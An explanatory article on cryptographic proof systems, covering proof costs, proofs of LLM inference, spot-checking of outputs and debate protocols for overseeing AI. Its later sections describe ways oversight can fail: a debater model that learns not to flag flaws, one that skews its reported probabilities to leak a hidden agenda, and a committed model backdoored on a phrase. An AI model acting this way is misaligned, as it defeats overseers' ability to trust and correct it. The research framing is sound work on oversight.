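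*Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) then used the same equation to prove mutual correlated agreement without loss. For every fixed distance γ below capacity and long enough tables over prime fields, at most n^C challenges are bad, where C depends only on γ.

The theorem is consistent with the counterexamples. It requires a field in which adding 1 to itself reaches 0 only after more than k steps, which excludes binary fields. It also requires the distance from capacity to stay fixed as the table grows, whereas the counterexamples over prime fields move closer to capacity.

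Jeronimo reports that conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro were crucial to the main results. Harsha and colleagues, who worked on neither paper, found both papers very dense and had long conversations with Claude to understand them. They then wrote a simpler version of both proofs, which is better evidence that the results are correct than the preprints alone.

For the Prize, Jeronimo claims lower bounds on the safe distance at all four rates, but not its exact value. The bounds have little practical use so far, because the field must have more than 2^λ·n^C elements. For an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a table of 2²⁴ entries, a field of 2¹²⁴ elements is enough only if C is at most 1. If C were 10, the field would need 2³⁴⁰. In the proof, C is larger than the number of derivatives in the equation, and Jeronimo claims no useful guarantee for any particular short table. A designer who wants a proven security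 level at these sizes still has to calculate the number of queries using roughly the Johnson bound.

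## What proofs cost, including proofs about neural networks

The number of queries mainly affects proof length and checking time. The prover's work consists of running the computation, extending the trace and hashing the result. Many systems also need one-time preparation, such as committing to a neural network's weights. Designers can often reduce one of these quantities by increasing another, so a single figure is a poor measure of a system.

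### Where the prover's time goes

Flock, a proof system from 2026, proves that a batch of BLAKE3 hashes is correct. BLAKE3 splits its input into 64-byte blocks and applies a step called a compression to each. Guan and colleagues measured Flock's prover on one core of a Graviton4, an Amazon server processor. The prover took 19.8 seconds for 2²⁰ compressions, with 128 bits of security per round.

The witness, which here means all the values the prover commits to, had 2³⁴ bits. That is 16,384 bits per compression, compared with 512 in a block, because the proof has to cover every intermediate value. Each compression took the prover about 19 microseconds. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts plain hashing at a few hundred nanoseconds per compression on one core, so proving takes very roughly 50 to 100 times as long. Code that hashes several blocks in parallel is faster and would make the ratio larger.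 Small batches are much less efficient because of fixed overhead. With only 256 compressions, the prover needed about 350 microseconds for each.

Guan and colleagues explain part of this overhead. Flock's prover has to encode every proof string in full, even though the verifier will read very few entries, because it can't build a Merkle tree over entries it hasn't written. It also needs a larger security margin to guard against private retries. Their own version of the prover, which relies on rewinding, avoids the hashing and part of the encoding, uses a smaller field, and takes about half as long.

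The choice of field also matters. BLAKE3 combines 32-bit words by addition, rotation and XOR, which compares two words bit by bit. *PoSME* (2026) explains that in a binary field, XOR is addition and a rotation only relabels the bits. Only the carries in the 32-bit additions need multiplications, 7,168 of them per compression. A prime field has no such shortcut, so Solberg's circuit for BLAKE3 splits each word into bytes, looks up XORs in tables and commits to 5,344 numbers of 31 bits per compression, about ten times as many bits as Flock. Prime fields have the advantage for ordinary integer arithmetic.

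A prover can run out of memory before its running time becomes a problem. Sable, which proves the output of language models, has a trace of about 600 billion numbers for a text of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words). At four bytes each, that is 2.4 terabytes, and the graphics processor (GPU) Solberg used has 96 GB. The prover therefore works through the model one layer at a time, in two passes, and recomputes values instead of storing them. It still needs 72 GiB of memory on the GPU and 175 GiB in the host computer, and a text twice as long doesn't fit.

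### Proofs about proofs

A prover can shorten a long proof by recursion, which means proving that a verifier would accept it. The prover runs the verifier as an ordinary program, records the trace and writes a second proof about that run. Checking a proof takes far less work than the original computation, so the second proof is quicker to make and usually shorter. The prover can repeat this step, and by the last repetition the tables are small enough to use a code of very low rate, which needs few queries.

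Recursion also lets many machines share the work. A prover can split a run into 64 segments, prove them in parallel, and then merge the proofs in pairs, which leaves a single proof after six rounds. Provers built to keep up with Ethereum, which adds a block every 12 seconds, divide the work among GPUs this way.

How much computation recursion takes depends on what the verifier computes, which in a hash-based system is mostly hashes. Sable's verifier originally computed 17.8 million BLAKE3 compressions to check a proof for 4,096 tokens. Solberg reduced this to 4.2 million, partly by arranging the data in fewer, longer columns, since every query opens every column. Solberg also stopped the verifier from hashing the opened values into the record from which it derives challenges, which was unnecessary because it drew no challenges after that. These and other changes also shortened the proof from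 377 to 141 MB.

On the GPU, proving a compression takes about 1.3 microseconds in large batches, so 4.2 million take about 5.5 seconds, or 6% of the time for the main proof. This estimate excludes 11 million multiplications in a large field, for which Solberg has not yet built a circuit. A hash function designed for proof systems, such as Poseidon, would reduce the computation needed for recursion several-fold, but it would add an assumption.

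Recursion weakens the security argument in two ways. First, the layers' errors add up. Sable's main proof has an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ per round, which leaves room for four more layers before the total exceeds 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Second, the random oracle model no longer covers the whole construction, because a truly random function has no program whose execution anyone could prove.

### Turning a neural network into equations

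Someone who sends a prompt to a hosted language model can't tell whether the advertised model answered or a cheaper one. With a proof of inference, the provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. For each request, it then proves that the model with those weights turns the prompt into the output returned. Sable and FlashProve both do this. Anthropic and academic collaborators presented FlashProve in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

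Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of matrix products. Take the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Modulo 17, their product C has rows (2, 5) and (9, 16). The verifier can check all four entries at once:

1. It draws two random numbers, say r = 3 and s = 5.
2. It adds the rows of A with weights 1 − r = −2 and r = 3, which gives (7, 8).
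3. It adds the columns of B with weights 1 − s = −4 and s = 5, which gives (10, 12).
4. It computes 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 = 166, which is 13 modulo 17.
5. It applies both sets of weights to C and gets 16 − 50 − 108 + 240 = 98, which is also 13.

If the prover had claimed 0 instead of 16 for the last entry, step 5 would have given 11.

For large matrices, the sum in step 4 has thousands of terms. Sum-check reduces checking it to checking one value of the encoded A and one of the encoded B. If B holds weights, the verifier checks B's value against the published commitment. A usually holds the output of earlier steps, so the prover must next prove that A's value is correct. The proof therefore starts at the model's answer and works backwards to the prompt.

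This check takes little computation compared with the matrix multiplication itself. One of the larger matrix products in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights, takes about 580 billion multiplications for 4,096 tokens. Once the prover has the result, sum-check takes on the order of 160 million operations. Nearly all of Sable's proving time goes into committing to intermediate values and checking the steps between the products.

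Those steps include functions that no low-degree polynomial can express, such as the exponential in attention, which computes how much weight each token gives to earlier ones. Sable stores the exponential in a table of 2²³ entries. The prover shows that every pair of input and output is in the table, using sums of fractions like those that connect the tables of a zkVM.

At this scale, a cheating prover could get past the lookup check by repeating a false entry. Modulo 17, for example, a false entry *a* that occurs 17 times adds 17/(r − a) to the sum, which is zero, so the verifier doesn't detect it. Sable's prime is about two billion, and a proof for 4,096 tokens makes 108 billion lookups, so a false entry could be repeated as many times as the prime. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into 103 groups of at most 2³⁰ and keeps a separate count for each.

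### Rounding to integers

Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the GPU software or the number of requests in a batch. A tiny difference can change one token and then all the tokens that follow. A proof of exact inference needs a function with a single correct result, so the provider has to define an integer version of the model and serve that version.

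The verifier can then check the rounding. To show that 1,000 divided by 64 rounds to 16, the prover writes 1,000 + 32 = 16 × 64 + 8, and a lookup confirms that the remainder, 8, is between 0 and 63. As in a zkVM, the numbers must also stay small enough not to wrap around at the prime. Sable multiplies 8-bit numbers, and a sum of 2¹⁵ of these products stays below 2²⁹, a quarter of the prime.

The integer version is less accurate. Solberg tested Qwen2.5-32B on Wikipedia text and found that its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, was 8.3% higher than with the usual 16-bit arithmetic. The most likely next token differed at 13.7% of positions. Two common 8-bit formats raised perplexity by only 0.7% and 1.6%. The loss was smaller on practical tasks, with accuracy falling from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on school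 mathematics problems.

Rounding two attention inputs to 8 bits caused more than a third of the loss in perplexity. Using 12 bits would recover it, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% longer for 4,096 tokens and 68% longer for 16,384.

### The largest models so far

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU to prove the inference of a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens, according to Solberg. FlashProve was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but, as a mixture of experts, uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

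| System and model | Tokens | GPU | Proving time | Proof size | Verifier on one core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | 21 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 18.8 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 362 MB | 40.2 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 s | 111 MB | 20.2 s |

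Sable's security level is based on proven bounds, so it doesn't depend on the conjectures that Crites and Stewart disproved. That level includes 30 bits of proof-of-work. The verifier makes 153 queries, and the opened values take up more than half of the shortest proof for Qwen2.5-32B.

Proving is slower than plain inference by a factor that depends on the comparison. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's software needs to run the integer model. Compared with a widely used inference program with 8-bit arithmetic, the factor is about 90 for 4,096 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, proofs take only 17 times as long as inference with Solberg's software, mainly because that software generates text slowly with this model. The factor is 41 if only the time to read the prompt is counted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its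 provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times, per GPU, compared with the common inference program vLLM. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second for a different model, but Infobae notes that the company hasn't published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results. Outsiders can't check figures like these by rerunning the code, as they can with Sable or FlashProve.

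Checking a proof takes the verifier 18.8 seconds, whereas a suitable GPU can run Qwen2.5-32B for 4,096 tokens in under two seconds. However, the verifier needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights. The same inference involves about 270 trillion arithmetic operations, which would take about 44 minutes on a processor core that managed 100 billion per second. Most of the verifier's time is Python overhead, and Solberg expects a fully compiled version to take a few seconds.

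FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, but this adds little time per request because one commitment serves about 16 million requests. The number is limited because each proof reveals a few positions of the encoded weights, and the commitment can hide the rest only until a certain number have been revealed. Sable's commitment has no such limit because it does not hide the weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a client would have seen enough positions to reconstruct all the weights, so Sable currently suits only models whose weights are already public.

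*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this overhead. The prover commits to the trace with a Merkle tree, and the verifier opens entries along randomly chosen paths through the network. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds for the language model Llama-2-7B and a smaller image classifier. But it brings back the weakness of plain sampling, since a single altered value may lie on none of the chosen paths. Swapping in another model is still easy to catch because it changes values throughout the trace.

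### What a proof of inference establishes

An accepted proof shows that this output came from running particular weights, as a particular integer function, on a particular input. Proofs differ in how much of the output they cover. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop, so a provider can't cut an answer short. If the model picks tokens at random, the proof also shows that the seed was derived from a number the client chose. A provider could still refuse to answer until a client's number leads to a reply it likes, so clients would have to track refusals.

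FlashProve's main benchmark checks one token per request. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token didn't measurably change its speed. But none of 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider that uses ordinary software would therefore fail an exact check, and a rule that accepts some deviations gives a dishonest provider more freedom. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

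How much the proof assures a client also depends on where the commitment came from. If the provider supplies it along with the answer, it could be a commitment to any model. Anyone can recompute the commitment for a model with public weights, but clients of a closed model have to trust whoever tells them which commitment is the right one.

Even then, the proof doesn't show that the answer is true. If the model wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the provider can still prove that the model gave that answer. The proof also doesn't show that the weights are safe, since a provider can commit to the weights of a model trained to behave badly on a certain phrase. Outside evaluators can test a model and later use proofs to confirm that the public is getting the same one, a use Anthropic proposes. The evidence about safety then comes from their tests, which they would have to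 run on the integer version because it often chooses different tokens from the original.

The input needs separate checking too. Sable's verifier needs the full text the model received, including any instructions the provider put before the prompt, and it rejects a proof if the provider hid any added text. But the proof is still valid if the prompt contains a forged document.

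## Which outputs can be spot-checked

A client can use a proof of inference to check which model wrote a contract, but not whether the contract is good. A weak verifier can check its quality by reading just a few positions only if three conditions hold. First, a formal rule must define what counts as correct. Second, the producer must supply the output, or a derivation of it, in an encoding that spreads errors across many positions. Third, the producer must commit to that encoding before learning the verifier's random choices.

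In a STARK, the formal rule is the set of equations that the trace must satisfy. It can be any rule that a program can apply, because a zkVM turns the program's run into equations. The proof shows only that the program accepts the output, so a wrong output can pass if the program defines correctness badly.

Ordinary prover software can encode a derivation once someone supplies it, so the producer doesn't have to work with polynomials directly. The checker could also do the encoding, but it would have to read the whole derivation, which takes about as much work as checking it line by line. Hash-based arguments don't avoid the encoding either, because Chiesa and Yogev showed that every succinct argument in the random oracle model can be turned into an IOP.

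Soundness allows the producer to know the checker's entire program, but not its coin tosses for the current proof. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) gives the example of a computation that queries a black-box judge Q times about an input and outputs the majority answer. If the vote isn't close, a cheating prover must falsify many answers to change the result, and a few random checks would find one of them. Now suppose the checker uses no secret or randomness and makes far fewer than Q queries. For every non-interactive scheme of this kind with short public parameters, the paper constructs a judge for which a prover can get a false result accepted. That judge is tailored to the scheme, so the theorem does not show that an ordinary judge would be exploitable. The paper's own scheme gives the checker a secret key that hides which answers it will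 look at.

### A proof, a program and a contract

A mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean meets the conditions easily. The formal rule is the proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The producer can run the checker in a zkVM, with the theorem as public input and the long proof as private input. The resulting STARK shows that the checker accepted some proof of this theorem. The verifier needs the theorem, the identity of the checker and the STARK, but not the proof itself.

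Anyone with enough computing power can run the proof checker directly, which is much faster than proving that it ran. If proving took 1,000 times as long as running the checker, it would save work overall once more than 1,000 people wanted to check the theorem. Proving that the checker ran also helps a verifier that can't store or read the original proof, or an author who wants to keep that proof secret. Somebody still has to read the theorem and confirm that it states what they meant. The proof checker must also be correct, and so must the zkVM's equations, which in RISC Zero's case once allowed a false remainder.

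A program with a full specification falls under the same case if the producer also writes a formal proof that the program meets the specification on every input. Without such a proof, spot-checking a program means testing it, which has the same weakness as plain sampling. For example, a program that takes one 64-bit number might fail on just one input, and a billion random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it.

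Engineers often check hardware and protocols with a model checker, a program that determines whether any state a system can reach violates its specification. *iSMC* (2026) combines a model checker with an interactive proof, so a randomised verifier can check the model checker's result.

The specification has to be complete, though. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Leaving this out is the same kind of mistake as leaving an equation out of a zkVM, and a valid proof that the program meets the incomplete specification will not reveal it.

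*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses legal contracts to illustrate the difficulty of checking outputs that have no full specification, an example it credits to Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. Training a language model to write contracts requires someone to judge whether each draft is good. That depends on every passage, and a human expert can't read hundreds of pages to produce a single training label. If one page of a 300-page contract contains a ruinous clause, a lawyer who reads 15 random pages finds it with probability 5%.

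Encoding the text of the contract would improve those odds only if, as with a transcript, the encoding also included the rule that the clause breaks. Some such rules are easy to write down, for example that every defined term has a definition, every cross-reference has a target, and the instalments add up to the price. An ordinary program can check these quickly, so a contract of this length doesn't need a proof system for them. The lawyer has to judge whether an indemnity clause is acceptable to this client.

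*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, while a human reviewer may err. If the lawyer misses one bad clause in ten on the pages they read, the chance of finding the contract's bad clause by reading 15 pages falls to 4.5%, and reading the whole contract raises it only to 90%.

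### Models that prove their own answers

Where a formal rule exists, a model can learn to give a proof with its answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such a model self-proving. The model first gives an answer, then tries to convince a fixed, hand-designed verifier that the answer is correct.

The verifier's soundness holds for every question and every model, but a model's ability to prove its answers is measured only on average. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a question drawn at random from a given distribution. A model with verifiability β answers such a question correctly with probability at least β − s, where s is the soundness error.

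They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 2,310 and 858 the answer is 66, and the proof consists of the integers 3 and −8. The verifier checks that 66 divides both numbers and that

3 × 2,310 − 8 × 858 = 66

Any number that divides both 2,310 and 858 also divides the left side, so no common divisor can exceed 66. If the model's answer were 33, it would still divide both inputs, but no pair of integers could complete the proof, because the left side is always a multiple of 66. This verifier never accepts a wrong answer, so its soundness error is zero.

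Amit and colleagues compared several ways of training a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates proofs that the verifier has accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it generates its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This requires a model that already succeeds some of the time, so Amit and colleagues started from one trained on transcripts. In a variant of transcript learning, the training data also includes intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which produces the two integers.

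| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained on plain transcripts failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, although only 1.2% were wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers were therefore correct, so a rejection is only weak evidence that an answer is wrong. Models trained with intermediate steps proved nearly all of their correct answers. They also proved answers for pairs of numbers that need more steps of Euclid's algorithm than the training examples showed, so they had learned more than how to carry out those steps one by one.

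The experiment doesn't test spot-checking, because the verifier reads the whole proof and uses no randomness. The definition also covers verifiers that send random questions over many rounds, but there is little reason for a model to write a Reed–Solomon codeword token by token. The model can write a formal proof, and software can then encode it without arithmetic mistakes. The training methods are also limited because they produce a separate model for each task.

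The reinforcement method is now used well beyond arithmetic. Amit and colleagues count reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now common in training large language models, as an implementation of it. Rewarding a model for verified answers during training improves only its average accuracy, so a user who wants the guarantee for a particular answer has to run the verifier on that answer.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) replace the hand-designed verifier with a neural network that learns from labelled examples how to query one or more provers and decide whether a piece of code does what a task description requires. They consider programming tasks described partly in ordinary language and partly through implicit knowledge of the world, and assume that writing a formal specification for these tasks is impractical.

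A learned verifier lacks the soundness guarantee of classical proofs, which covers every input and every prover, because training can measure errors only on the examples in a dataset. Hammond and Adam-Day also consider training against the worst example instead of the average. This is closer to soundness, but the worst example in a dataset may be much easier than one a dishonest prover would construct. They still expect learned protocols to scale better to real systems than hand-designed ones.

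### Why the theorems fail with a black-box judge

The PCP theorem does not guarantee spot-checkable proofs for a computation that consults the lawyer. Such a program might split the contract into clauses, ask the lawyer about each one and combine the answers, and the prover would have to prove that the program accepts the contract. In complexity theory, a result relativises if it still holds when the computation may consult any black-box judge in this way. Neither the PCP theorem nor IP = PSPACE, Shamir's result about problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, relativises.

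The problem arises when the prover turns the computation into polynomials. Suppose the judge accepts a clause unless two yes-or-no facts about it, x and y, are both 1. A verifier that knew this rule could write it as 1 − xy. At the end of a sum-check modulo 17, it might need the value at x = 9 and y = 4, as in the opening section's example, and would compute 1 − 36, which is 16 modulo 17.

If the judge is a black box, the verifier has no formula. The judge can say what happens when x is 0 or 1, but "x is 9" does not describe any clause. The value at that point does follow from the judge's four real answers, as the weighted sum

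7·J(0,0) + 2·J(0,1) + 7·J(1,0) + 2·J(1,1)

With the answers 1, 1, 1 and 0, this again gives 16. But changing any one of the four answers changes the result. A question described by 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and the verifier would need the judge's answer to every one. The prover could send the result instead, but the verifier could not check it.

Letting the judge answer questions at such points would help only if its answers happened to fit a polynomial of low degree, and a random judge's answers almost certainly would not. Richard Chang and co-authors proved in 1994 that IP = PSPACE fails for a random judge with probability 1, and Lance Fortnow pointed out the same year that the PCP theorem doesn't relativise either.

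### One false answer among N

So far, this shows only that the known encoding method fails. A simple computation shows that no other method can work for every judge. The computation sends the judge N yes-or-no questions and outputs whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so one false answer flips the result. Suppose the prover sends a list of all N answers, one of them false. A verifier that puts k randomly chosen questions to the judge finds the false answer with probability k/N. With 10,000 questions, 100 checks find it with probability 1%.

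Requiring the prover to send an elaborate proof instead of a list doesn't change the odds. Suppose the judge's answers are independent coin tosses. A dishonest prover picks one of the N questions at random, pretends that the judge gave the opposite answer, and then does what an honest prover would do with that altered judge. Every codeword, quotient and Merkle tree it sends is correct for the altered judge. The altered answers still look like independent coin tosses, so nothing in the proof reveals which one the prover changed. A verifier that asks the real judge k questions includes the changed one with probability at most k/N. Otherwise it sees exactly what it would see in an honest proof, and accepts.

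The dishonest prover does no more work than an honest one, so limiting its computing power doesn't help. Interaction doesn't help either, because the prover can answer every challenge honestly on behalf of the altered judge.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no succinct argument in the random oracle model (ROM) can cover all computations that query the random function. As Goldwasser and Kalai describe it, the result rules out any verifier whose number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the computation, even in interactive arguments that are sound only against provers with bounded computing power. The result is also relevant to recursion, because a hash-based verifier queries the random function too.

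*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) uses the computations from Barbara and colleagues' proof to obtain a similar result about secrecy. It shows that, in the random oracle model, arguments for computations with a black-box judge cannot in general hide the prover's secret input from the verifier. A company therefore could not rely on a general method to prove that a confidential document satisfies such a judge while keeping the document secret.

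Some computations with a judge are still easy to check, which is consistent with these results. If the program asks 10,000 questions and takes the majority, and the vote is 7,000 to 3,000, a prover has to falsify at least 2,000 answers to change the result. Twenty random checks would then find a false answer with probability about 99%.

### Must a result relativise?

Because of these difficulties, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argues that, as a rule of thumb, a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The people who oversee AI systems can answer questions, but nobody can write their judgement down as a circuit, let alone ask them about points in a finite field. Chen and colleagues take Irving's rule as their starting point. Irving's own work has focused on debate between two provers, which relativises.

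Irving applies the rule only to messy settings in which something like a human does the checking, and accepts that other techniques can work where a stronger verifier is available, as with self-proving models. He would welcome a counterexample, because methods that do not relativise are often more powerful. He also doesn't regard relativisation as sufficient, because giving the prover and verifier access to the same judge models human intuition and its limits but leaves out the limits of the machine's own intuition.

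Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who worked on alignment at OpenAI, recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the company's alignment team wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem could help a weak verifier force a powerful AI to tell the truth. These theorems all start from a mathematical statement of the claim being checked. Nobody has such a statement for the claim that an AI will be nice and do what its users want, and Aaronson suggests that finding one may be "90% of the problem". He still hopes the approach will lead somewhere.

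The two objections are closely related. When nobody can formalise the claim, only a black-box judge remains, and the parity example shows what a verifier then loses. Aaronson's objection is harder to answer, because even a proof system that relativised perfectly would only show what the judge would say. If the judge is a lawyer who misunderstands a clause, the proof will show only that the lawyer would give that mistaken reading.

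One reply is to formalise part of the task. "This software does what the customer needs" may have no formal definition, but "this software never sends the customer's files to another machine" may have one, and a proof of the second claim is useful even if nobody can define the first. Formalising part of the task gives less protection in the contract example. If the client can verify the arithmetic and cross-references, a dishonest drafter will put the harmful clause where only judgement can find it.

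Goldwasser and Kalai instead make the judge's answers checkable. The judge signs each question together with its answer, using a digital signature, and the prover shows that the computation used only signed answers. A formal rule determines whether a signature is valid, so the proof system can check it and the verifier doesn't have to consult the judge. This works even for the parity of N judgements, because the prover would have to forge a signature to change any judgement. Security depends on the assumed difficulty of a lattice problem called learning with errors.

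This suits a database whose operator can sign every reply automatically. It saves much less work when the judge is a person, who still has to answer every query in the computation. A short proof could convince any number of clients that a lawyer had read and signed off all 300 pages of the contract, so they wouldn't need to read it themselves, but the lawyer would still have to read every page.

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of questions to one, but they need the strong assumption that the judge is a low-degree polynomial that also answers at field points. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all the computation's questions to the judge, and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with those questions and answers. The verifier picks a random point u, has the prover open G(u) and F(u), and asks the judge whether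 F(u) is its answer to G(u).

A small example modulo 17 shows why one question is enough. Let the judge's answer to z be z² + 1, and let the computation's questions be 5, 7 and 9. These are the values of G(t) = 5 + 2t at t = 0, 1 and 2, and the true answers are 9, 16 and 14. A prover that changes the last answer to 15 has to commit to F(t) = 9 + 11t + 13t². At u = 5, the question is G(5) = 15. The judge answers 5, but F(5) is 15. F(t) matches the judge's answer to G(t) only at t = 0 and t = 1, so 15 of the 17 possible points expose the prover. In a large field, almost every point does, even if the computation involves millions of questions and any one answer could change the result.

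Any database of bits can be extended to a polynomial that answers in this way. But somebody the verifier trusts must compute the polynomial's value at a random point, and that value generally depends on every entry, like the weighted sum of four answers above. This is possible for a database operator, but not for a lawyer who would have to judge every clause that anyone might write. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards judges that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Such a model would provide a formula for human judgement, but the formula would be only as accurate as what the model had learned.

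## Checking computations that depend on human judgement

When a computation consults a human judge, no encoding can spread one false answer over a whole proof string. The verifier can instead have a second prover look for the false answer, or accept only computations whose output changes only if many answers are false.

### Two provers who disagree

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two models defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which one has won. Debate and interactive proofs can both settle every problem solvable with polynomial memory, but only the result for debate relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties can query the same oracle.

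The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater does little more work than the computation takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose debater A claims that a review of T steps, some of which require asking the judge a question, ends in "accept", and debater B disputes this.

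1. A carries out the review and writes a transcript of every step.
2. B carries out the same review, names one step that A got wrong, and lists the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads those entries and works out the one step itself, asking the judge if the step calls for it. If A's entry is right, A wins. Otherwise B wins.

An honest A wins whichever step B names. If the claimed output is false, at least one entry doesn't follow from the earlier ones. An honest B finds it by redoing the review, whereas plain sampling would probably miss a single false step. Each honest prover needs O(T log T) time. The verifier asks the judge at most one question, of length l, and needs O(l log T) time.

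The verifier never reads the whole transcript, so A might change an entry after hearing B's objection. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the verifier and both debaters question independent copies of A and B that cannot communicate with each other. A copy of A that doesn't know which step B has attacked can't adjust its answer to the attack. With a language model, the copy can be the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. Babai and colleagues proposed a similar check in 1991, using a second copy of the prover's program.

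Debate also works without cross-examination, but the verifier then has more to read. A describes the complete state of the computation at the halfway point, and B says which half contains the error. Twenty rounds narrow a million steps to one. The verifier has to read every state in full, so if the review keeps a 300-page contract in memory, the verifier reads 300 pages about twenty times.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the judge as random. In their example, A reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to decide whether one study has a methodological flaw. A states the probability that a human rater would find one, say 75%. If B objects, the verifier asks many raters and checks whether close to 75% of them find a flaw.

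The number of judgements is then O(K²), where K measures how sensitive the final result is to small changes in the judge's probabilities. This number does not depend on T, but the constant is very large. With K = 1, the published protocol's formula gives about 20 million judgements on the disputed question. A version the team formalised in Lean uses different constants.

### What an honest debater needs

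Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, both with an incentive to argue, and one of them truthful. This matters most after training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using human judgements only during training. When the system is in use, people trust one model's output unless the other points out a flaw, so if the second model has learned not to point out flaws, people will trust every output.

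Training rewards B for winning, and the theorems guarantee that the debater on the correct side has a winning strategy that it has enough compute to carry out. They don't guarantee that training will find that strategy. The honest side also has to predict the judge almost perfectly. If a review contains 10,000 judgements and A predicts each with 99.9% accuracy, about ten entries will be wrong. B needs only one of them to win the deterministic version, even if A's final output is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list handling debaters with an imperfect model of the judge as an open problem.

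A flaw can also be too hard to find. Suppose A multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and claims that the product N is prime because no number from 2 up to the square root of N divides it. B runs a fast primality test and learns that the claim is false, but to win, B must point to the false part of the argument. A repeatedly splits the range in half, and each time B has to say which half contains a divisor. Answering correctly every time amounts to factoring N, which nobody knows how to do efficiently at this size, so B has to guess in most of the roughly one thousand rounds.

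Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem in 2020. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by covering only computations whose whole transcript A can write down and B can redo. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and five co-authors proposed another variant, prover-estimator debate. If the argument meets a stability condition, an honest debater can win with computing power comparable to its opponent's.

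*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a problem that remains even when the truthful debater wins. A debater may have several winning arguments and can choose among them to serve another purpose. For example, if the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, the debater can prove that it is unsafe using evidence that also blames the maintenance crew. The question was not about the crew, but the opponent has no false statement to attack.

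They model this with the random judge, and A raises every probability it reports by a small amount Δ if some hidden hypothesis is true and lowers it by Δ if the hypothesis is false. If Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150K, the shift changes A's chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. The leaked information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until it reaches a constant share of the uncertainty about the hypothesis.

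The leak is slow. With K = 1, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. A debater who argues in ordinary language can select and order true evidence much more freely, so the bridge is more worrying, but the theorems don't cover it. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let B object to a persistent drift over the last W reports. This exposes shifts of about 1/(d√W), or 1/15,000 for W = 10,000, but the verifier then has to check the whole window.

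### One prover and many answers
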